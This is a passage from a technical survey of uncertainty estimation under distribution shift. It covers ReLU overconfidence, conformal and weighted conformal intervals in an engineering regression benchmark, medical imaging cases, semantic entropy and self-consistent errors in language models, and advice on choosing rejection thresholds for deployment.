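3. If one feature grows without limit, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. It cannot keep entering new regions, because there are finitely many, and a straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it.
4. Inside this last region, the raw output for each class changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing output and the others grows without limit.
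5. The softmax function, which converts raw outputs into probabilities, turns this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, suppose a network has one input, a lab value x, scaled so that all training patients lie between −2 and 2. Its log-odds of illness are

z(x) = −2 + 3 · max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Above x = 1, both units are on and the formula simplifies to 2x − 1.

| Lab value | Log-odds of illness | Probability of illness | Entropy (bits) |
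|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 19 | above 0.99999999 | below 0.000001 |

If a second hospital reports the test in different units, so that an ordinary patient's value arrives as 10, the network's predicted probability of illness is close to 1. The entropy of this prediction is far lower than for any patient in the training data, even though training provided no information about values near 10. For values below zero, both hidden units output zero, so the probability stays at 0.12 however low the value is.

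Ulmer and Cinà prove that, for ensembles and dropout, total entropy, the disagreement score and the variance of the class probabilities also settle at fixed values as inputs move further from the training data. These values need not be low. Far from the data, each member typically gives one class a probability of 1. If all five members of an ensemble predict illness, total entropy and the disagreement score are both zero. If one member predicts health instead, both are 0.72 bits.

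The proof assumes that no rate of change in the last region is zero. Settling at a fixed value along a straight line does not require this assumption, as the left side of the example shows. Full confidence requires a single class whose output grows fastest. If two classes tie for the fastest growth because the boundary between them runs parallel to the direction of change, their probabilities can settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

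On artificial data with two features, Ulmer and Cinà found large open areas of constant uncertainty for single networks, dropout and an ordinary ensemble. The areas were less apparent for an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. The random prior functions described earlier have a similar effect.

The result applies to extreme values of continuous features. It does not cover the discrete features in Detavernier and De Bock's experiments, and it only partly explains overconfidence on corrupted photographs, because their pixel values have fixed limits. It also does not show that predictions far from the training data are wrong. If a higher lab value always means a higher risk, the prediction at x = 10 may be correct, but the entropy would be equally low if it were wrong.

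### What later work changed

Newer image classifiers stay better calibrated under distribution shift than the networks of 2019. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the most recent models, particularly those without convolutions (filters that slide over an image), were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration deteriorated less under shift. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement.

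*Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* (Roschewitz et al., 2025) reports that ensembling is still one of the most effective ways to keep models calibrated under shift. The best results came from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. Correcting each member's probabilities before averaging worked better than correcting the average. Both studies measured calibration, but not whether wrong predictions got higher uncertainty scores than right ones.

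Another response to the ReLU problem is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà mention models of the input distribution and networks designed to be sensitive to distance. Many such methods measure distance between a network's learned features, so they can miss changes that those features do not reflect.

Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, give an example from cancer diagnosis. They trained the same kind of network on two sets of images of the same prostate tissue, one of stained slides in ordinary colour and one from an infrared microscope. The infrared images contain more information, but accuracy on new patients was 76.4% with infrared and 83.9% with stained slides. The infrared networks made little use of shape and texture. Replacing each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removes all spatial detail, lowered accuracy by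 less than half a percentage point.

Oh and colleagues then rejected the predictions with the highest epistemic scores, using 11 scores based on learned features, raw outputs or gradients. With every score, the remaining predictions were less well calibrated for infrared than for stained slides. They attribute this to the infrared networks hardly representing gland structure, which often differs between difficult and easy cases. They tested calibration after rejection rather than accuracy, so this is indirect evidence about whether the scores detect errors.

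### An engineering benchmark with three degrees of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) notes that most studies of uncertainty under shift concern classifiers. One study it cites, *Calibration, Architecture, and Distribution Shift in Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Šabanović, Krčmar and colleagues, 2026), examined the calibration of tabular classifiers after adding Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the features. Lawal and colleagues instead studied regression models, which predict a number, and expressed uncertainty as intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

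The study compared 12 methods on seven public datasets, with five repetitions each, and tuned every method on source data only. It tested each model on three kinds of data.

- No shift: the test cases are a random sample from the same source as the training cases.
- Soft shift: training and test data overlap but have different proportions. On most datasets, the chance that a case belongs to the training source falls as some physical variable rises. It is 82% one standard deviation below the variable's mean and 18% one standard deviation above it.
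- Hard shift: the test cases come from conditions that the training data lack, as the following table shows.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training data | Test data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
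| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a turbine's compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | One type of fault | That fault and a new one |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December | From 1 December |

On the first five datasets, hard shift requires models to extrapolate beyond the training range of an input. On the last two, the inputs mostly stay within their training range, but their relation to the outcome changes.

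A Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, dropout and a deep ensemble all include some estimate of epistemic uncertainty in their intervals. NGBoost uses decision trees to predict a mean and a spread, and three quantile methods directly predict the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of outcomes should fall. These last four methods do not include uncertainty about the fitted function.

The other four methods use conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals by testing a trained model on held-out cases. In the simplest version, the developer computes the model's absolute errors on, say, 99 held-out cases and takes the 95th smallest. The developer then adds this number to each new prediction and subtracts it to get an interval. Whatever the model, the interval contains the true value with at least 95% probability, provided the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable,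 meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Other versions widen a quantile method's intervals or scale the margin by a Gaussian process's uncertainty. The weighted version, discussed below, can also abstain.

The next table gives each method's coverage, averaged over the datasets. The last column gives the average interval width as a multiple of the outcome's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
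|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Quantile boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
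| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal, quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Conformal, weighted (answered cases only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Without shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only slightly in most cases, but coverage in the worst subgroup was usually 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. On three datasets, the subgroups are ranges of the shifting variable, so the worst subgroup tends to be the one furthest from the training data.

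The 11 methods that always give an interval were meant to cover 95% of true values, but under hard shift their mean coverage was between 40% and 75%. The type of shift made more difference than the method. Mean coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two.

Coverage fell most where prediction error grew most, because the intervals did not widen enough to match the larger errors. Hard shift multiplied the typical error by 1.4 on the power plant data and by 70 on the yacht data. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, the growth in error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage.

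No method was consistently best. Lawal and colleagues ranked the methods by a score that penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value, and found no significant difference between them under hard shift (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test could have missed a real difference.

Tuning settings on the original data did not help with hard shift either. A new setting's improvement on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.40 with its improvement under soft shift, but only 0.04 with its improvement under hard shift.

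Conformal intervals can fail even without shift if the calibration cases are too similar to the training cases. The jet engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues split measurements at random between training and calibration, instead of keeping each engine's measurements together, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, because the model makes smaller errors on engines it was trained on. A hospital with several records per patient would face the same problem.

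### How the intervals fail

Decision trees cannot extrapolate, because a tree gives every input beyond its last split the same prediction and interval. In one run on the energy data, Lawal and colleagues set every training building's glazing to 40%. Quantile forests and conformal quantile trees predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned for 25% glazing, while the observed average was 25.4. The tree methods' coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04 on this dataset and zero on the yacht data. Conformal calibration did not help, because it widened the intervals according to errors made inside the training range.

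A Gaussian process does widen its intervals away from the data, by an amount that depends on its kernel, the function that sets how quickly the relation between two outcomes weakens as their inputs move apart. In the simplest case, with one noise-free observation, a prior standard deviation of 1 and the common squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation at distance d is

√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)),

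where ℓ is the kernel's length scale. At a distance of 2, it is 0.99 if ℓ = 1 but only 0.47 if ℓ = 4. One model treats the new point as almost unknown, while the other is still fairly confident. The training data may fit both values of ℓ about equally well.

The choice of kernel strongly affected coverage in the benchmark. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process covered every test case in the naval data, but its intervals were too wide to be useful, averaging twice the full range of the outcome. When tuning replaced the kernel, coverage fell to 0.80. The conformal version's coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.54 on the same data, but the same kind of change raised its coverage on the energy data from 0.25 to 0.72.

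Deep ensembles ranked their errors well, but their intervals were too narrow. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between interval width and error size had a median of 0.65 and a mean of 0.52 over the datasets, so the ensemble's members tended to disagree more where they were more wrong. Even ideal widths would not reach a correlation of 1, because chance affects the size of each error. But the intervals covered only 60% of the true values. If the errors were normally distributed and all intervals were too narrow by the same factor, they would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to cover 95%.

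The median correlation was between 0.22 and 0.23 for the quantile tree methods and about zero for the constant-width conformal method. Rescaling the intervals would not raise these correlations. The ensemble's main problem is its scale, which could be corrected with labelled cases from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a rescaling learned from the original data would work.

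*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) also supports using ensembles under strong shift. It reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the variance of a five-network ensemble and the size of its errors, probably because the networks learned different functions where data were sparse. The correlations for dropout were between about 0.21 and 0.45 across all conditions, but dropout was more dependable than the ensemble when the ensemble's networks converged to similar functions.

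### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new data. The weight of a case with features x is

w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x),

the ratio of how common such cases are in the new and the old data. If these weights are exact and only the input distribution has changed, the coverage guarantee holds again. In practice, a developer estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires unlabelled inputs from the new source.

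The new case also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method allows for the possibility that it is infinite. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, no finite interval can guarantee 95% coverage, and the method abstains. Suppose there are 100 held-out cases, 90 with a weight of 0.1 and ten with a weight of 5, for a total of 59. A new case with a weight of 0.1 has 0.2% of the total after its own weight is added, so it gets an interval. A new case with a weight of 5 has 5/64, or 7.8%, so the method abstains.

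The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much information remains after weighting. In this example, the 100 held-out cases have an effective sample size of 14. With equal weights, a 95% interval requires at least 19 cases.

Lawal and colleagues found that the method gave intervals for nearly all cases under soft shift when the effective sample was large, and often abstained when it was small. Under hard shift, it abstained on an average of 85% of cases.

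| Dataset | Effective sample, soft shift | Abstained, soft shift | Coverage when it answered, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage when it answered, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 0.95 | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 0.94 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 0.97 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 0.90 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 0.94 | 100% | – |
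| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 0.96 | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 0.97 | 68% | 0.95 |

On six of the datasets, Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights from how they had constructed the shift. Under soft shift, the method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, so poor weight estimates were not the reason it abstained. A larger calibration set would help more than better weight estimates.

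Abstention is the right response to extrapolation, because errors on 28-day-old concrete do not determine the size of errors on older concrete. But the method rejected an average of 98% of cases on the five extrapolation datasets, so it did not separate good predictions from bad ones. The roughly eight concrete predictions it accepted per run also had coverage of only 0.67, below the target.

The good coverage on the jet engine and air quality data is not guaranteed, because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and comparing inputs alone cannot reveal such a change. Checks on earlier data can be misleading. In one run on the air quality data, the Gaussian process and the conformal quantile trees covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process and 86% to 93% for the conformal method.

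### Finding errors in retinal images

Error-detection AUROC can fall less than accuracy does under distribution shift. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs and gave each pixel an uncertainty score. The Dice score measures the quality of the marking. It is twice the number of correctly marked vessel pixels divided by the sum of marked pixels and true vessel pixels, so a perfect result scores 1.

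Maganti then added noise and blur to the test images. The strong version also reduced their resolution by a factor of four. The last column shows how much the error rate among accepted pixels falls when a reviewer takes over the most uncertain pixels in each image.

| Shift | Dice score | Error-detection AUROC | Reduction in error rate after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
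| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under strong shift, the Dice score fell by 75% and the uncertainty score's AUROC fell by 14%, so Maganti concludes that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation. This comparison understates the uncertainty score's decline, because a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. The score's advantage over chance fell from 0.265 to 0.155, a loss of 42%, though it still contained some information about the errors.

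Deferral removed about three times as large a share of the error rate under strong shift as under mild shift, but the AUROC, which averages over the whole ranking, was almost the same for both.

The Dice score also does not determine how many pixels are wrong. If 12% of pixels belong to vessels, a network that finds a tenth of those pixels and raises no false alarms has a Dice score of 0.18 and is wrong about 11% of all pixels. A network that marks the entire image as vessel has a similar Dice score of 0.21 but is wrong about 88% of pixels. To detect these errors, an uncertainty score would have to flag a small minority of pixels in the first case and most of the image in the second.

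Results on real changes were better. Maganti applied the network, without retraining, to two other collections of retinal photographs that had different cameras and annotation methods, one of them from children. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.727 on both, while the AUROC went from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other. The changes in AUROC are within the study's uncertainty, since it varied between 0.71 and 0.83 across five ways of splitting the training images. But the results show that a network can lose accuracy at a new site without its uncertainty scores becoming clearly worse at finding errors.

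Error detection also depended on how the score was computed. On unshifted images, a score based on how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or rotated had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.833 for an ensemble of five networks. Dropout reached 0.722 in the main comparison but 0.838 in another experiment with the same number of passes, so it is uncertain how much better the flip-and-rotation score is than dropout. Vessel errors are concentrated at edges and thin tips, where flipping or rotating the image easily changes the prediction.

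### Finding errors in Alzheimer's forecasts

In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, the study described at the start, the average epistemic score rose on a new group of 300 patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, fell from 0.883 on the original group to 0.749 on the new one.

The score also helped to find the errors. The 30% of records with the highest epistemic scores contained about 61% of the misclassified cases, roughly twice as many as a random 30% would. The score had a correlation of 0.34 with whether a prediction was wrong. If a quarter of all predictions were wrong, about half of those in the high-score group would be wrong, compared with 14% of the rest. Rechecking the high-score group would therefore be worthwhile, but it would miss about 39% of the errors.

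These figures cover only the new patients, so they do not show whether the ranking was better or worse than for the original ones. Some of the rise in the average may also be due to the mix of patients. In the original group, the model had higher epistemic scores for people with dementia than for healthy people, and dementia was more common in the new group.

Missing data may have made the uncertainty scores too low. The new group's data lacked six of the cognitive measures that the model uses, and the researchers filled the gaps with averages from the original training data. These averages are typical of the training data even when the patient is unusual. A hospital that fills in missing test results this way could lower the uncertainty scores of the patients it has the least information about.

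## Language models and text classifiers

A language model is trained on a very large collection of text and then generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even in such a large collection, many facts appear only once or twice and some languages hardly appear at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the training documents containing the answer to each of a set of questions, and found that models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five.

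Distribution shift occurs when people ask questions unlike the training text, such as questions in a language it barely covers. It also occurs when the training text often repeats something false, because the most common answer in training is then wrong.

### Token entropy, sequence likelihood and semantic entropy

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and mean token entropy is its average over an answer. Sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.36. A low likelihood means high uncertainty, but long answers tend to have low likelihoods whether or not they are right.

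Both scores depend on wording as well as meaning. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might write "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. The entropy over its answers is then 1 bit, all of it due to wording. Semantic entropy removes this effect in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. The usual test is whether each of two answers implies the other, according to a separate language model.
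3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, or add up its answers' likelihoods, and take the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made it a standard way to detect wrong answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares it, on five sets of questions, with entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The average error-detection AUROC was 0.79 with grouping and 0.74 without. Most of the difference came from biomedical questions (0.84 against 0.68), and the gain on each of the other four sets was about 0.03 or less.

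Results on newer models are weaker. *U-Space* (2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on general knowledge, mathematics and difficult exam questions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69, while output length alone had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.70. A score can therefore appear to detect missing knowledge when it mostly reflects how much the model wrote.

### Why a repeated error looks like knowledge

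Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the answers fall into three meaning groups of six, three and one. The semantic entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.30 bits.

The central weakness of semantic entropy is that it does not detect errors the model repeats consistently. If all ten sampled answers are the same wrong answer, the score is zero, as it would be for ten identical right answers.

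Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree on that answer with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while a hundred samples will almost certainly include a different one.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that when a question has exactly one right answer, high entropy guarantees epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot give much of it to the right answer. Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty for a single question. It is reassuring only if the model rarely makes confident errors, which missing or misleading training data can cause.

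*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several scores detect self-consistent errors, where 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's standard answer. On science and trivia questions, across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Sequence likelihood also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63.

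The low AUROCs for semantic entropy follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has zero entropy, so it can never score as more uncertain than a correct answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

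The share of errors that are self-consistent largely determines the overall AUROC. If the AUROC is 0.91 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC is 0.86 when a tenth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.68 when half are. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that when a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time on some datasets.

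Misconceptions in the training text may cause some self-consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the values overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. More text from the same sources would probably repeat the same misconceptions.

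A second model can reveal some of these errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained an error detector on the internal activations of two models instead of one. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, this detector needs labelled answers for training.

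### Rare facts

Uncertainty tends to be higher for rare facts. *ComparisonQA* (2024) compared questions about common and rare knowledge, and every model it tested was less accurate and more uncertain on the rare ones. It measured uncertainty with a score based on sequence likelihood for open models and with the models' own statements of confidence for the others. In the biographies used to train the detector in *SpanUQ* (2026), the target uncertainty averaged 0.48 for little-known subjects and 0.16 for famous ones.

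These averages do not show whether wrong answers about rare facts get higher scores than right ones. *SpanUQ* tested this for its own detector, whose AUROC was 0.937 for little-known subjects and 0.953 for famous ones. This result is encouraging, but it does not apply to plain entropy because the detector was trained on examples of uncertain text. The test set also contained a balanced mix of uncertainty levels, unlike the questions that users would ask.

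Entropy can also rise when errors do not. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) gave models four-option questions about causal statements, some of them from the models' training text. Accuracy on those statements was within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on newer sentences. The Pythia models had higher entropy on paraphrased sentences than on the originals, but they were no less accurate on the paraphrases. Their accuracy was close to chance on both, so it had little room to fall.

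### Languages with little training text

Translation is a useful test of distribution shift because it changes the language of a question without changing the fact being tested. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four Mistral and Llama models the same questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The table gives averages over the four models.

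| Question | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Urdu | Semantic entropy AUROC, English | Semantic entropy AUROC, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a place | 77% | 26% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Country of a place | 78% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Official language | 81% | 38% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the performance of error detectors drops much less than the models' accuracy. This is clearly true for questions about official languages, where semantic entropy worked as well in Urdu as in English. For questions about capitals, the conclusion depends on the scale. AUROC fell by only 12 points while accuracy fell by 51, but the relative losses were similar. AUROC's advantage over guessing shrank by 57%, from 0.21 to 0.09, and accuracy fell by 66%.

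On questions about capitals, the smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.67 in English to 0.53 in Urdu, while the largest model's fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. Some of the decline may come from marking errors. A person who checked a sample of these answers agreed with the automatic marking 90% of the time in English and 80% in Urdu. Disagreements often occurred because the automatic marking had rejected a correct name with a different spelling.

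Token entropy was much higher in Urdu than in English. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average entropy of the first token on the capitals questions was 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. A fixed threshold would therefore flag more Urdu answers, as it should. But Datta and colleagues note that models split Urdu into more and rarer tokens, which spreads out the probabilities. Part of the increase may therefore come from how the model tokenizes Urdu rather than from how well it knows the capitals.

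They also trained classifiers to detect errors from the models' internal activations. On capitals, one version had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Urdu when trained on answers in the same language. When trained only on English answers, it scored 0.52 in Urdu, hardly better than guessing. The activations contained information about the Urdu errors, but the classifier needed labelled Urdu answers to use it.

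### Questions with several right answers

Entropy can be high even when a model has learned everything it needs to answer a question. If a question has four right answers and the model gives each a quarter of the time, the semantic entropy is 2 bits even though every answer is correct.

Tomov and colleagues tested this on questions with several right answers, using the frequency of each answer in Wikipedia as its true probability. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. They then measured how often, of two answers, the one with the higher score also had the higher epistemic uncertainty, so guessing would score 0.5. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia with one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of ambiguous questions and 0.57 to 0.67 on another. The disagreement score of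 an ensemble of three language models fell further, from at least 0.85 on the trivia to about 0.5 on the first ambiguous set.

This definition assigns high epistemic uncertainty to some models that are always right, so these results do not show that entropy misses wrong answers. For example, one question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the true probabilities are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is 2.75 bits.

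In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test that counts any right answer as correct. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering. The next table shows the average over five models, including GPT-4.1.

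| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

When a question has one right answer, errors come mainly from missing knowledge, and all three scores detected them well above chance. Semantic entropy did no better than mean token entropy, which needs the model to generate only one answer. When a question had several right answers, the uncertainty scores were too high for correct responses. On vague questions the scores were too low, because the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that sequence likelihood often beat semantic entropy on ambiguous questions, and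 that adding a signal of ambiguity improved error prediction.

### Text classifiers under domain shift

The standard scores can be computed directly for text classifiers, with no need to sample answers. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained multilingual BERT, a relatively small language model, to separate simple sentences from complex ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They then applied it to encyclopedia articles for adults and children and to Spanish news with simplified versions. Macro F1, which averages over the two classes and falls when the model misses sentences in a class or wrongly assigns sentences to it, dropped from 0.83 to about 0.68. This tests natural shift rather than noise added in controlled amounts.

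On familiar data, single-pass entropy had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70, depending on the language. The top softmax probability had the same AUROCs because the two scores rank predictions identically when there are only two classes. Total entropy from 20 dropout passes was no better, at 0.62 to 0.65. An isolation forest, which flags sentences whose internal representations are unusual, did best, at 0.67 to 0.78.

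The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed under distribution shift. The table shows how many percentage points macro F1 rose when the classifier rejected the 15% of sentences with the highest scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sentence's representation is from the nearest class centre.

| Test data | Single-pass entropy | Dropout total entropy | Dropout disagreement | Mahalanobis distance | Isolation forest |
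|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.1 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| English encyclopedias | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| French encyclopedias | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Spanish news | −0.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | −3.1 | −0.3 |

Dropout total entropy beat single-pass entropy on all five test sets, with an average gain of 3.2 points compared with 1.4 for single-pass entropy. It also beat the disagreement score on four of them, although that score is the one meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. The advantage was already present at a 5% rejection rate, where rejecting by single-pass entropy lowered F1 by 0.9 points on the Catalan data and 1.8 on the Spanish news. Dropout took about 13 times as long as a single pass.

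The size of the benefit is uncertain. On the Spanish news set, which contains only 334 sentences, the gain was 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0 across five training runs. On the Spanish encyclopedias, the advantage over single-pass entropy was 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. Among the encyclopedia sets, the advantage was largest for Catalan (2.7 points) and English (2.1 points). Of these two languages, only Catalan was new to the classifier, so the benefit did not depend simply on whether the language was new.

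An uncertainty score can detect some errors even when rejecting predictions by that score barely raises macro F1. On the Catalan data, about 36% of all predictions were wrong, compared with 44% of those rejected by single-pass entropy and 54% of those rejected by dropout entropy. Rejection by single-pass entropy therefore raised accuracy slightly, but macro F1 also depends on how the rejected sentences are divided between the two classes. When Khallaf and Sharoff rejected 1% of familiar sentences, 58% of the rejected predictions were wrong. They misread this figure as the share of all errors captured, but with about 18% of predictions wrong, 1% of the sentences can contain at most 5.5% of the errors.

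## What to do before relying on a score in deployment

A test with scarce data and feature noise shows which scores flag errors under conditions the developer created, but the deployment setting may resemble none of them. The developer therefore still has to choose a score and a rejection threshold, then check the threshold on labelled cases from that setting.

### Choosing the score

The choice of score depends mainly on what the developer can compute. With one trained model and two classes, using entropy, the margin or the top probability leads to the same predictions being rejected, so the top probability is the natural choice, as it is the easiest to interpret. It is also a good starting point with more classes if the aim is to reduce the number of errors.

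If retraining is possible, a small ensemble is usually worth the extra compute. Total entropy is a sensible default score, since it ranked at or near the top for image classifiers, naive Bayes and text from a new domain. The disagreement score better indicates whether the model lacks data.

If the model is generative, the developer should include the local robustness score in the comparison, because it needs no retraining and did slightly better than entropy for naive Bayes on small, noisy samples. For generative forests, the developer should avoid single-model entropy, because the predictions with the lowest entropy were often wrong. The hybrid ordering, which combines uncertainty and robustness, improved results too little to be a first choice.

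A developer who has spare labelled cases can also use them to learn how to combine the scores. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression that estimates whether a prediction is right from its top probability, margin and entropy, the disagreement between random passes, and a second model's prediction. The developer then needs other labelled cases to check the threshold.

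Uncertainty scores are best compared by the model's accuracy at the planned rejection rate, in the hardest condition that the deployment setting could plausibly resemble. If the confidence interval for the difference between two scores includes zero, the one that needs less compute is the better choice.

### Why an old threshold can fail

Suppose 10% of a classifier's predictions are wrong at one hospital. A threshold on the uncertainty score accepts 90% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, so 4.7% of the accepted predictions are wrong, which is within a 5% limit. At a second hospital, 25% of the predictions are wrong. Even if the threshold accepts the same shares there, 12.9% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The error-detection AUROC can be identical at both hospitals because it does not depend on how common errors are.

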